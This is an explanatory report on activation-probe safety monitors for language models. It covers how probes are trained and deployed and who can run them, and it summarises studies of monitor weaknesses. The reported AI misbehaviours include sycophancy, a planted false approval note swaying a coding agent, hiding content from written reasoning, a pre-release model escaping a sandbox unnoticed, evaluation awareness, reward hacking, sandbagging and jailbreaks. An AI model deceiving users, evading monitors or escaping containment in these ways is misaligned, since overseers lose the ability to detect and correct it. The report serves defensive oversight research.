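# Who can run internal-state safety monitors: API, open-weight and on-device deployment

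## What is an internal-state monitor, and what does a party need to run one?

An internal-state monitor is a program that checks a language model for signs of risk by reading its activations, the numbers the model computes while it works. The risk might be a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or a model that is deceiving its user. A text monitor, the more familiar kind, looks for the same risks in what the user and the model write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists the possible inputs to a monitor: the model's actions, its outputs, its activations and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. All of these except the activations are text or records that a person can read like text.

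Who can run a monitor depends on whether it reads text or activations. Anyone who takes part in the conversation can save the text and check it later. Activations exist briefly in the memory of the computer that runs the model, and whoever controls that computer decides whether anyone else gets them.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose parameters anyone can download, has 80 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. One pass through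 all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every possible next token. To write a paragraph, the model repeats this process for each new token.

Each layer adds to its input and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, engineers speak of a "residual stream". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector for one token after layer 31 is

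h₃₁ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₁ + m₃₁)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and the perceptron of layer k contribute. The activation at layer 31 is thus a running total of all the work up to that point. The probes described below read these running totals.

The usual explanation for why a monitor can use such a list of numbers is the linear representation hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further a vector points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. The weak version is enough for a monitor if the risk it is meant to detect is one of those concepts.

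### How a probe works

The most common internal-state monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that Google DeepMind used for its own models. The engineers collect prompts and label each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless). They run every prompt through the model and save the activations at a single layer near the middle. Without changing the language model, a fitting program then searches for a vector of weights, w, and a number, b, that bring the probe's scores close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones.

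For the simplest probe, the score of a prompt with n tokens is

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j, w·xⱼ multiplies w and xⱼ entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose training produced w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, and a prompt has two tokens. The first has the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), which gives 3.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 3.5. The second has (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), which gives 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The average is 2.0, adding b makes it 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The monitor flags the prompt if the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, but not if it is set at 0.8.

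The example also shows how averaging can hide a suspicious token among harmless ones. If eight more tokens like the second one follow the first two, the average falls to 0.8, the sum with b to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, and they designed variants that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest-scoring short stretch, instead of an average over the whole text. Another common variant, the attention probe, learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

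Fitting can be even simpler. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They wrote a handful of statements in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the model's average activation on one set of answers from its average on the other. The resulting direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, though no example used in the fitting contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this worked because the trigger shifted the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups of prompts. Misbehaviour might be much harder to detect in a model that wasn't built for such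 an experiment.

A high score does not prove that the model is using the concept. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the target in the training data. Both problems are serious for a researcher who wants to explain a model's behaviour. A monitor only needs accurate alarms, so it matters less whether the model uses the information, but it matters a great deal whether the probe has learned a mere correlate, because that can cause false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe for high-stakes conversations, built on Llama-3.3-70B, that flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit. Deleting the word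 "emergency" stopped the alarm.

### How good is a probe?

Raising a monitor's threshold lowers its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, but raises its false negative rate, the share of bad cases it misses. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.0.

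AUROC can make a monitor look more useful than it is. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which read layer 31 of 80, reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on conversations quite unlike their training data. But at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. On a service with a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, a probe that performed at this level would catch 43 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 230 would be real, which is too few to justify blocking users. McKenzie and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend using the probe as the first stage of a cascade, in which it screens every conversation and a monitor that needs more compute examines the doubtful ones.

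Other targets are harder to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes for signs that a model has recognised a test as a test. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them even its result at the most favourable position was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485 across all four. The fact that a party has a probe therefore means little unless we know what the probe is meant to detect and what data it was tested on.

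### The parties and the three ways of deploying a model

Suppose an insurance company offers its customers a claims assistant. The developer is the firm that trained the underlying model. The host is the cloud company whose machines run it. The deployer is the insurer, which built the model into a product, and the end user is the customer. An auditor is an outside party, private or governmental, that examines the model or the safeguards around it.

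One organisation often fills several of these roles. Google trains Gemini, runs it on its own servers and sells products built on it, so it is the developer, host and deployer. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is the host and deployer but not the developer. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is the host, deployer and end user.

Who hosts a model depends largely on how it is deployed. When a company serves a model through an API (application programming interface), the model stays on the host's servers, and the deployer sends text in and gets text back. When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can become a host. In on-device deployment, the model runs on the end user's own phone or laptop, although the maker of the device or its operating system may still control which software can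 read the memory. These modes overlap, since cloud companies sell API access to open-weight models and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a phone. For monitoring, knowing who runs a particular copy of a model is therefore more informative than knowing whether the model is "open".

### Four conditions

A party that wants to run an internal-state monitor, and to have the monitor make a difference, needs four things.

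1. It can read the forward pass. Either it runs the model itself, with software that lets it copy out activations, or the host hands them over. For the host the numbers come almost free, because the model has to compute them anyway in order to answer.

2. It has a probe fitted to that checkpoint, meaning that exact version of the weights. The weights w describe a direction in one model's activation space. In a model with longer or shorter vectors the multiplication is not even defined, and in another model of the same size the direction will in general mean something else. Further training of the same model is the awkward case. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on oversight in May 2026, and Taylor, its lead author, lists among the open research problems how far concepts drift inside a model during reinforcement learning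 and whether the drift makes probes harder to train afterwards. Until somebody knows, a careful operator tests the probe again after every update and refits it where necessary.

3. It has labelled data to train the probe and to test it. Artificial data goes a long way: McKenzie and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write and label their training examples. But as few as 32 examples from the setting in which the probe would actually work improved it noticeably, which favours whoever holds real traffic. Testing needs separate data, and preferably data of a different kind. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompt between training and test sets. They left long prompts out of training because those take far more computing power to train on, but they included them in the test, which therefore measured how a probe copes with a kind of input it has not met before.

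4. It has the power to act on the score. It can stop the answer, pass the case to a person, close an account or, in the case of a regulator, order somebody else to do so. An alarm that reaches nobody with such power is a research result.

Different parties can meet different conditions. A developer could publish a ready-made probe alongside its open weights, so small hosts would not have to meet the second and third conditions themselves. A host could run a probe that its customer supplies and return only the score. A university group that downloads an open-weight model can meet the first three conditions but have no control over what a company running the same model does with a dangerous request.

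### Live monitoring, replay and audit

The conditions are more demanding at some stages of oversight than at others. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Activations can be used at all three stages.

Live monitoring scores every request as the model processes it. Only live monitoring can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, and it must run inside the host's serving system. Kramár and colleagues report that Google now runs probes this way on versions of Gemini that the public uses.

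An investigator can examine a model's activations later by running a saved transcript through the same model again, which is known as replay. Nobody needs to store the activations because, for a given text, they depend only on the text and the weights, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. Replay comes too late to block anything, but it lets investigators use a probe invented in June to search conversations from March. It fails if the operator has deleted the old checkpoint, or if the log lacks part of the model's original context, such as the deployer's hidden instructions or the model's own reasoning. This is a practical reason for Taylor's recommendation that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour.

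In a one-off audit, an outside party examines the model for a limited time, usually with its own test inputs, and does not monitor the model after the audit ends. It may train probes to study the model, or it may check whether the company's probes detect what the company claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want periodic deep audits alongside continuous automated monitoring.

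### Black, grey and white boxes

Writers on auditing usually describe the first condition, the ability to read the forward pass, in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that later work draws on. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, and white-box access gives full access to its internals. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy the parameters.

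Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, have since published their own taxonomies of access, and Brundage and colleagues give definitions in a glossary. These sources disagree on the boundaries of the intermediate levels.

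| Source | Grey-box access includes | White-box access includes |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Some internal information, which can be activations or token probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning |
| Charnock and colleagues | Observing activations; token probabilities; fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Viewing and changing activations; gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective |
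| Hurel and colleagues | Selected activations; raw scores for possible next tokens; raw chain of thought | All internal states, weights, training data |
| Brundage and colleagues | Chain of thought, raw token scores, samples of internal logs | Weights, architecture, training data, all internal components |

Classifications also differ for items other than activations. Charnock and colleagues classify raw chain of thought as black-box access, while the last two rows list it as grey-box access. Those rows also include training data in white-box access, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically excludes it.

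The disagreement matters in practice for monitors. A linear probe only needs to read one layer's activations; it does not need gradients or the ability to change the model. An agreement that promises an auditor "grey-box access" might provide those activations, or it might provide only token probabilities and a few logs, which are not enough to run the probe. The safer term is activation access, meaning the ability to read activations with or without possession of the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them has this access automatically, while everyone else depends on the host to build a way to provide it.

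## Does a monitor need the model's internals, or is the text enough?

Access to a model's activations is worth having only if they contain information that never reaches the text, or the same information in a form that takes far less compute to use. The evidence that they save compute is strong, but the evidence that they contain extra information is mixed and depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

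### A millionfold saving, for the host

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, which they define as those whose text indicates that they might lead to significant harm. A careful reader could therefore, in principle, label every case from the transcript alone. The probes were trained only on synthetic conversations, but on varied real-world data they did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, with about a millionth of the computation.

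Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, which takes about 16,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the probe.

This count leaves out the 140 billion operations per token that Llama performs to produce the activations, which the host has to run anyway. The probe saves computation only for the host, because anyone else has to run the 70-billion-parameter model a second time to get the activations, which takes the probe's total to almost nine times that of the small text monitor.

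*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), by two OpenAI researchers, examined what a host could gain by spending more on monitoring. It used a version of GPT-4o to test ways of detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. The simplest method was to show the model a passage and ask it, for example, whether the passage contained violence. This worked reasonably well and needed no training data, but probes did substantially better once they had enough labelled examples.

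When labelled examples were scarce, the best method was a hybrid that Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. The host puts the finished conversation into a new prompt with the question about violence, runs the model again, and applies a probe to the resulting activations instead of reading the model's written yes or no. If the second run takes too much compute, they recommend a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had about half a million directions, of which 64 were active for any one token. Before adapting the autoencoder to chat, they trained it on activations from 136 billion tokens, more than all but a few parties outside a developer could collect.

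GPT-4o is several generations old, so the ranking of methods is now mostly of historical interest. Any API customer can still ask a model about a passage, but applying a probe to the answer still requires access to the model's activations. Prompted probing discards the activations from the original conversation and uses new ones, produced when the model rereads the conversation in a different format. Its strong performance raises the question of whether a monitor needs the original activations at all.

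### Does the original computation matter?

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) directly tests whether a monitor needs the model's internals or only the text. Its prediction target is what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances, which the transcript does not determine.

Their main task measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model reads a forum post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, for instance by urging a friend to surrender in a board game. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answers A (in the wrong) or B (not in the wrong). Oldfield and colleagues then run the same question without the hint. Write q* for the answer that the hint suggests, q for the answer with the hint and q₀ for the answer without it. The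 label is

y = 1 if q = q* and q₀ ≠ q*  
y = 0 if q = q* and q₀ = q*

and they drop the cases in which the model resisted the hint. Every transcript that the monitor sees therefore has the same shape, a hint followed by an answer that agrees with it. In some of them the hint changed the model's mind, and in others the model would have given that answer anyway. They also switched off written reasoning, so the model could not give itself away there.

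The monitor is more powerful than a linear probe. While a model reads a conversation, it saves intermediate vectors from every layer in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. Once the conversation is over, the monitor adds a new user turn that asks whether the answer would have changed without the hint. A LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, modifies the model's layers from a special token at the start of that question onwards. Training adjusts the adapter and the special token until the model answers "Yes" for y = 1 and "No" for y = 0. The adapter is inactive during the conversation, so it cannot affect the behaviour that the monitor is judging. Because the monitor can use the saved vectors from all layers and tokens, a poor score is less likely to mean that an engineer picked the wrong layer.

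Oldfield and colleagues first checked that these monitors could detect information absent from the text. They either added a random vector to the activations at one layer of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it, and trained a monitor to distinguish the two cases. The monitor succeeded even though the transcript contained no clue.

In the next three controls, the monitor got the cache that the model produced while reading an altered input, instead of the cache from the original run. For the paraphrased control, GPT-5.4-nano reworded the forum post without changing its meaning. The serialized control kept every word but packed the conversation into a single user message, with tags to mark the speakers. The system-prompted control kept the words and the turns, and only added an instruction at the start telling the model that it was seeing a replay of an earlier run. Each version had its own monitor, trained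 and tested on that version, and every monitor had to predict the label of the original run.

The table gives the average AUROC on the sycophancy task over five training runs. "Self-report" means asking the model the monitor's question without any training. "Answer margin" uses only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

| What the monitor gets | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
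|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

For every model, the monitor scores higher with the original cache than with any control, but the largest lead over the best control is only 0.014, for Qwen3-32B. For that model, given a random pair of cases, one where the hint mattered and one where it did not, the monitor ranks them in the wrong order about 3% of the time with the original cache and a little over 4% with the best control. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead over the serialized and system-prompted controls is small enough that it could be chance.

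A second task gave similar results. A coding agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and the data it fetched contained a planted note falsely stating that a human reviewer had already approved the change. When the agent accepted, the monitor had to detect whether it would have rejected the change without the note. The test could use only the two smaller models because the larger ones accepted nearly all changes or rejected nearly all of them. With the original cache, the monitors scored 0.94 on Qwen3-14B and 0.80 on Gemma-4-12B, each about 0.01 above the best control. The answer margin was erratic, scoring 0.56 on Qwen3-14B, not far from guessing, and 0.82 on Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the full monitor.

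The experiment found that a party loses little by having the model but not the original run. The figure of 0.014 does not measure the value of internals over text, because every control still runs the target model's own weights and reads its activations. Oldfield and colleagues cite mixed evidence on what a party loses without any access to the model. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models can explain their own activations better than other models can. Millicent Li and colleagues (2026) found that text-only methods did just as well on factual recall as methods that translate activations into words, and Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found that activations gave no gain in predicting how a model's answers would change.

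The average also obscures the cases in which the original computation helped most. In 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases, depending on the model, paraphrasing the post changed the label because the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording. The model was close to undecided in these cases, so an outsider who knows only the post's general meaning is unlikely to guess its answer. All the monitors did worse on these cases than on the others, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor with the original cache did best for all four models, often with a much larger lead than it had overall.

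In one further experiment, on Qwen3-14B, the monitor received only the run without the hint and had to predict whether the hint would change the answer. The original computation helped there too, so its value does not come only from capturing the hint's effect on the model.

These results all come from medium-sized models that gave one-letter answers without written reasoning. An agent that works for hours leaves a far longer transcript. Oldfield and colleagues did not test whether the extra text would reveal more about the agent's motives or make the relevant moment harder to find among thousands of harmless ones.

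### Monitoring after the fact

For the "Original" row, Oldfield and colleagues replayed the recorded tokens and trained the monitors on the resulting caches. They did not keep the caches from the runs that produced the labels. On Qwen3-14B they also trained monitors on live caches, and over five training runs the two sets of learning curves were almost identical.

Anyone with both the model's weights and the transcript can run an internal-state monitor after the fact, but the transcript alone is not enough. Suppose an agent built on an open-weight model deletes a company's database. The company, its insurer or a university lab can download the checkpoint, replay the log and apply whatever probes they have. If the agent ran on a closed model, the company can't compute the activations even if it has the full log, so it has to ask the developer to do it.

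Oldfield and colleagues replayed the full context token for token, and their controls suggest how much an imperfect record matters. On the sycophancy task, adding an extra system prompt or rearranging the turns lowered the monitors' score by at most 0.02, while paraphrasing lowered it by 0.07 to 0.10. A log that somebody has summarised, or rewritten to protect privacy, could lose much of its value for monitoring even if it keeps its meaning. The monitors in these controls were trained on records altered in the same way, so an existing monitor might do worse on an altered log.

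Replay has practical limits as well. Oldfield and colleagues processed one conversation at a time and kept the software versions and numerical precision fixed. A commercial host processes many conversations together on hardware that changes from month to month, which introduces small numerical differences. These are probably too small to move most scores by much, but the experiment was designed to exclude them, so it cannot confirm this. Replay also requires a full pass through the model. That is a modest amount of computation for one incident or a sample of a day's traffic, but replaying all traffic would roughly repeat the work of reading every conversation and eliminate the millionfold saving.

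### Can another model stand in?

An API customer who cannot read a closed model's activations might copy the conversation into an open-weight model as a proxy, run that model on their own hardware and probe its activations.

A proxy model should work for targets like the one McKenzie and colleagues studied. The text shows whether a conversation is about a medical emergency, and any competent model that reads it will probably represent that. But such a proxy is effectively a text monitor, because it uses none of the original model's internals, and the customer pays for its whole forward pass.

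The harder targets are facts about the original model: whether it is deceiving the user, whether a hint swayed it, whether it knows that its answer is wrong. There is little direct evidence on proxies for these. The closest is a study by Ashuach and colleagues (2026), which Oldfield and colleagues describe and build on. The study compares how well probes on a model's own activations and probes on another model's activations predict whether the first model will answer a question correctly. Their performance differs on questions that only one of the models gets right. This is likely because most questions are hard for both models or easy for both, so a probe on either model can succeed on those by measuring how hard the question is. In another experiment by Ashuach and colleagues, a probe still did well when the model read only a description of the people and things that the question mentioned,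 which also suggests that much of what such probes pick up is the topic.

A proxy could do well in testing and still miss flaws that only the closed model has, because there is no reason to expect the open model's activations to reflect them. A customer who tests a proxy should therefore report its results separately for cases where the two models behave differently.

None of this applies to a customer who rents an open-weight model through someone else's API. That customer can download the same checkpoint and replay the conversation on it if the host serves the published weights unaltered and the customer has the full prompt.

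### The text is becoming less informative

The comparison so far has considered text as it is today, but in December 2026 UK AISI published evidence that text is becoming a weaker basis for oversight. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can work out what a system is doing, and whether it is behaving as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening in the models UK AISI tests before release, some faster than the institute had expected.

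A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to read when a model solves a problem without writing down any working. Researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve this way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

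In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This result is harder to interpret because the models were following an explicit instruction, and the study has no figures on how often they do this unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that the relation between a model's control over its reasoning and how well monitors can read that reasoning varies between tests.

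Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网科技 notes, this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

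Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the problem to ordinary progress. Better pretraining and some architecture changes make models more capable without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

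How much this strengthens the case for reading internals depends on why text monitors fail. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three causes: the written reasoning omits the relevant information, includes it in a form nobody can follow, or states it clearly but the monitor still gets it wrong. If the monitor got it wrong, a better text monitor is enough, and anyone with the log can run one. If the information was never written down, the remaining evidence is in the model's actions and activations. The 40-minute result is an example of this. A model that solves a problem without writing must do the work in its forward passes, so the intermediate steps leave some trace in the activations but none in the text.

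The sandbox result supports the same conclusion less directly. The monitor there read only actions, so one that also read the written reasoning might have caught many of the escapes without activations. UK AISI considers that monitoring remains useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors sometimes fail even on tasks that a model cannot do without reasoning in writing, although its experiments tested only harmless behaviours.

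A trace in the activations is also useless without a probe that can find it, and probes have a mixed record. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying model internals, reports a clear internal signal when a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it, and probes that detect the signal in real time. Earlier work by UK AISI on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, was less encouraging. According to the essay *Rogue AI Agents*, probes for deception did well at first, while a text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder. The probes also got worse when the researchers moved on to larger models and harder tasks.

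Some of the trends that weaken text monitors may also weaken probes. A probe needs labelled examples of misbehaviour, and most of those come from tests. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, the examples will not resemble the misbehaviour the probe has to catch in use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that today's techniques can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but warns that oversight may be easier now than it will be later.

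Developers could also try to make the written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training objective that rewards a model for reasoning in a way that lets a monitor predict its behaviour. The objective improved monitorability in a range of settings, including for models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, but everyone who can see the written reasoning would benefit, even without access to activations. The gains have not been tested after further training or with a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

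## How do developers monitor models behind their own APIs?

A developer that serves its own model can read every forward pass, fit a probe to the exact checkpoint in use, use real traffic as data and stop an answer partway through. No other party starts with all four abilities. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of how they use them. The two designs are similar, with a probe screening all the traffic and a language model rechecking a small part of it.

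### A request's path through Anthropic's system

Anthropic's system guards its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that added a probe. This version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are called constitutional because language models write their training data from a "constitution" of rules. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making a chemical weapon.

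This version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model reads a user's question and writes its answer, a linear probe scores every token. The probe uses the activations from all the model's layers, joined into one long vector, whereas the probes of McKenzie and colleagues and of Google use a single layer. Each score is a logit, a number that is negative if the probe rates "harmless" as more likely and positive if it rates "harmful" as more likely. The server updates a running average with each new logit, so it has to store only one number per conversation, and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm.

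For most requests nothing more happens. If the running average crosses a threshold, the server passes the exchange to a text monitor, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. This monitor reads the question and the answer together. The final score combines both verdicts:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, with a cut-off of zero, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues. If the classifier's logit is −1 instead, the result is 0.65 and the system refuses.

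The probe's score still counts at this stage because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. The probe alone stopped almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, so its advantage may come from the larger model's ability to interpret the text rather than from access to the original computation.

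Training a probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it raises a difficulty of its own. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards fifty-fifty throughout the opening, because the same words carry both labels. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the training error at position t by

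w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σₛ exp(z̄_s)

where z̄_t is the averaged logit at t and the sum runs over all positions. Where the probe sees no harm, z̄_t is strongly negative and the position hardly counts, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer. Without these two changes the probe let through considerably more attacks.

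### Where the saving comes from

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a forerunner from 2025, give a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

A two-stage cascade runs a small monitor on all traffic and a larger one only on the share that the first passes on. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the Haiku classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on everything. A probe uses practically no compute as the first stage, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down to about 0.055. This is the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

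The comparison covered four systems. The "last generation" used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and people had found attacks that exploited this separation. The "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and answer together.

| System | Compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
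| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a total compute overhead of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the system. The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same Haiku classifier would account for a larger share of total compute on a model that takes less compute to run.

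The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real requests without acting on them. It ran on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of requests. Out of every million requests, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the classifier, and the whole system would refuse 500. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all traffic, and some of the 500 were presumably harmful. The system would therefore wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of traffic.

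Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, measured from the first version's rate of 0.38%. Measured from the last generation's rate of 0.073%, given in the table, the fall is about a third. The two systems in the table without a probe refused less than the one with it, so the probe's clear benefit was a saving in compute.

### Did the probe make the system harder to break?

Anthropic tested each system by paying people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Participants tried to answer eight questions about weapons using a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Language models graded each answer against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as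 a high-risk vulnerability.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four systems, and the table supports that, but the result rests on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about 50% of the time. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which they are not. The bounty rules and the model being protected also changed between rounds. A fair conclusion is that the probe cut compute by a factor of eight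 with no visible loss of robustness.

The question is also unsettled in theory. Anthropic's summary argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The 2025 forerunner raised the possibility that a probe might instead hold up worse under direct attack, because it is part of the model being attacked. It also pointed out that in any cascade, an attack that gets past the lightweight first monitor never reaches the stronger one.

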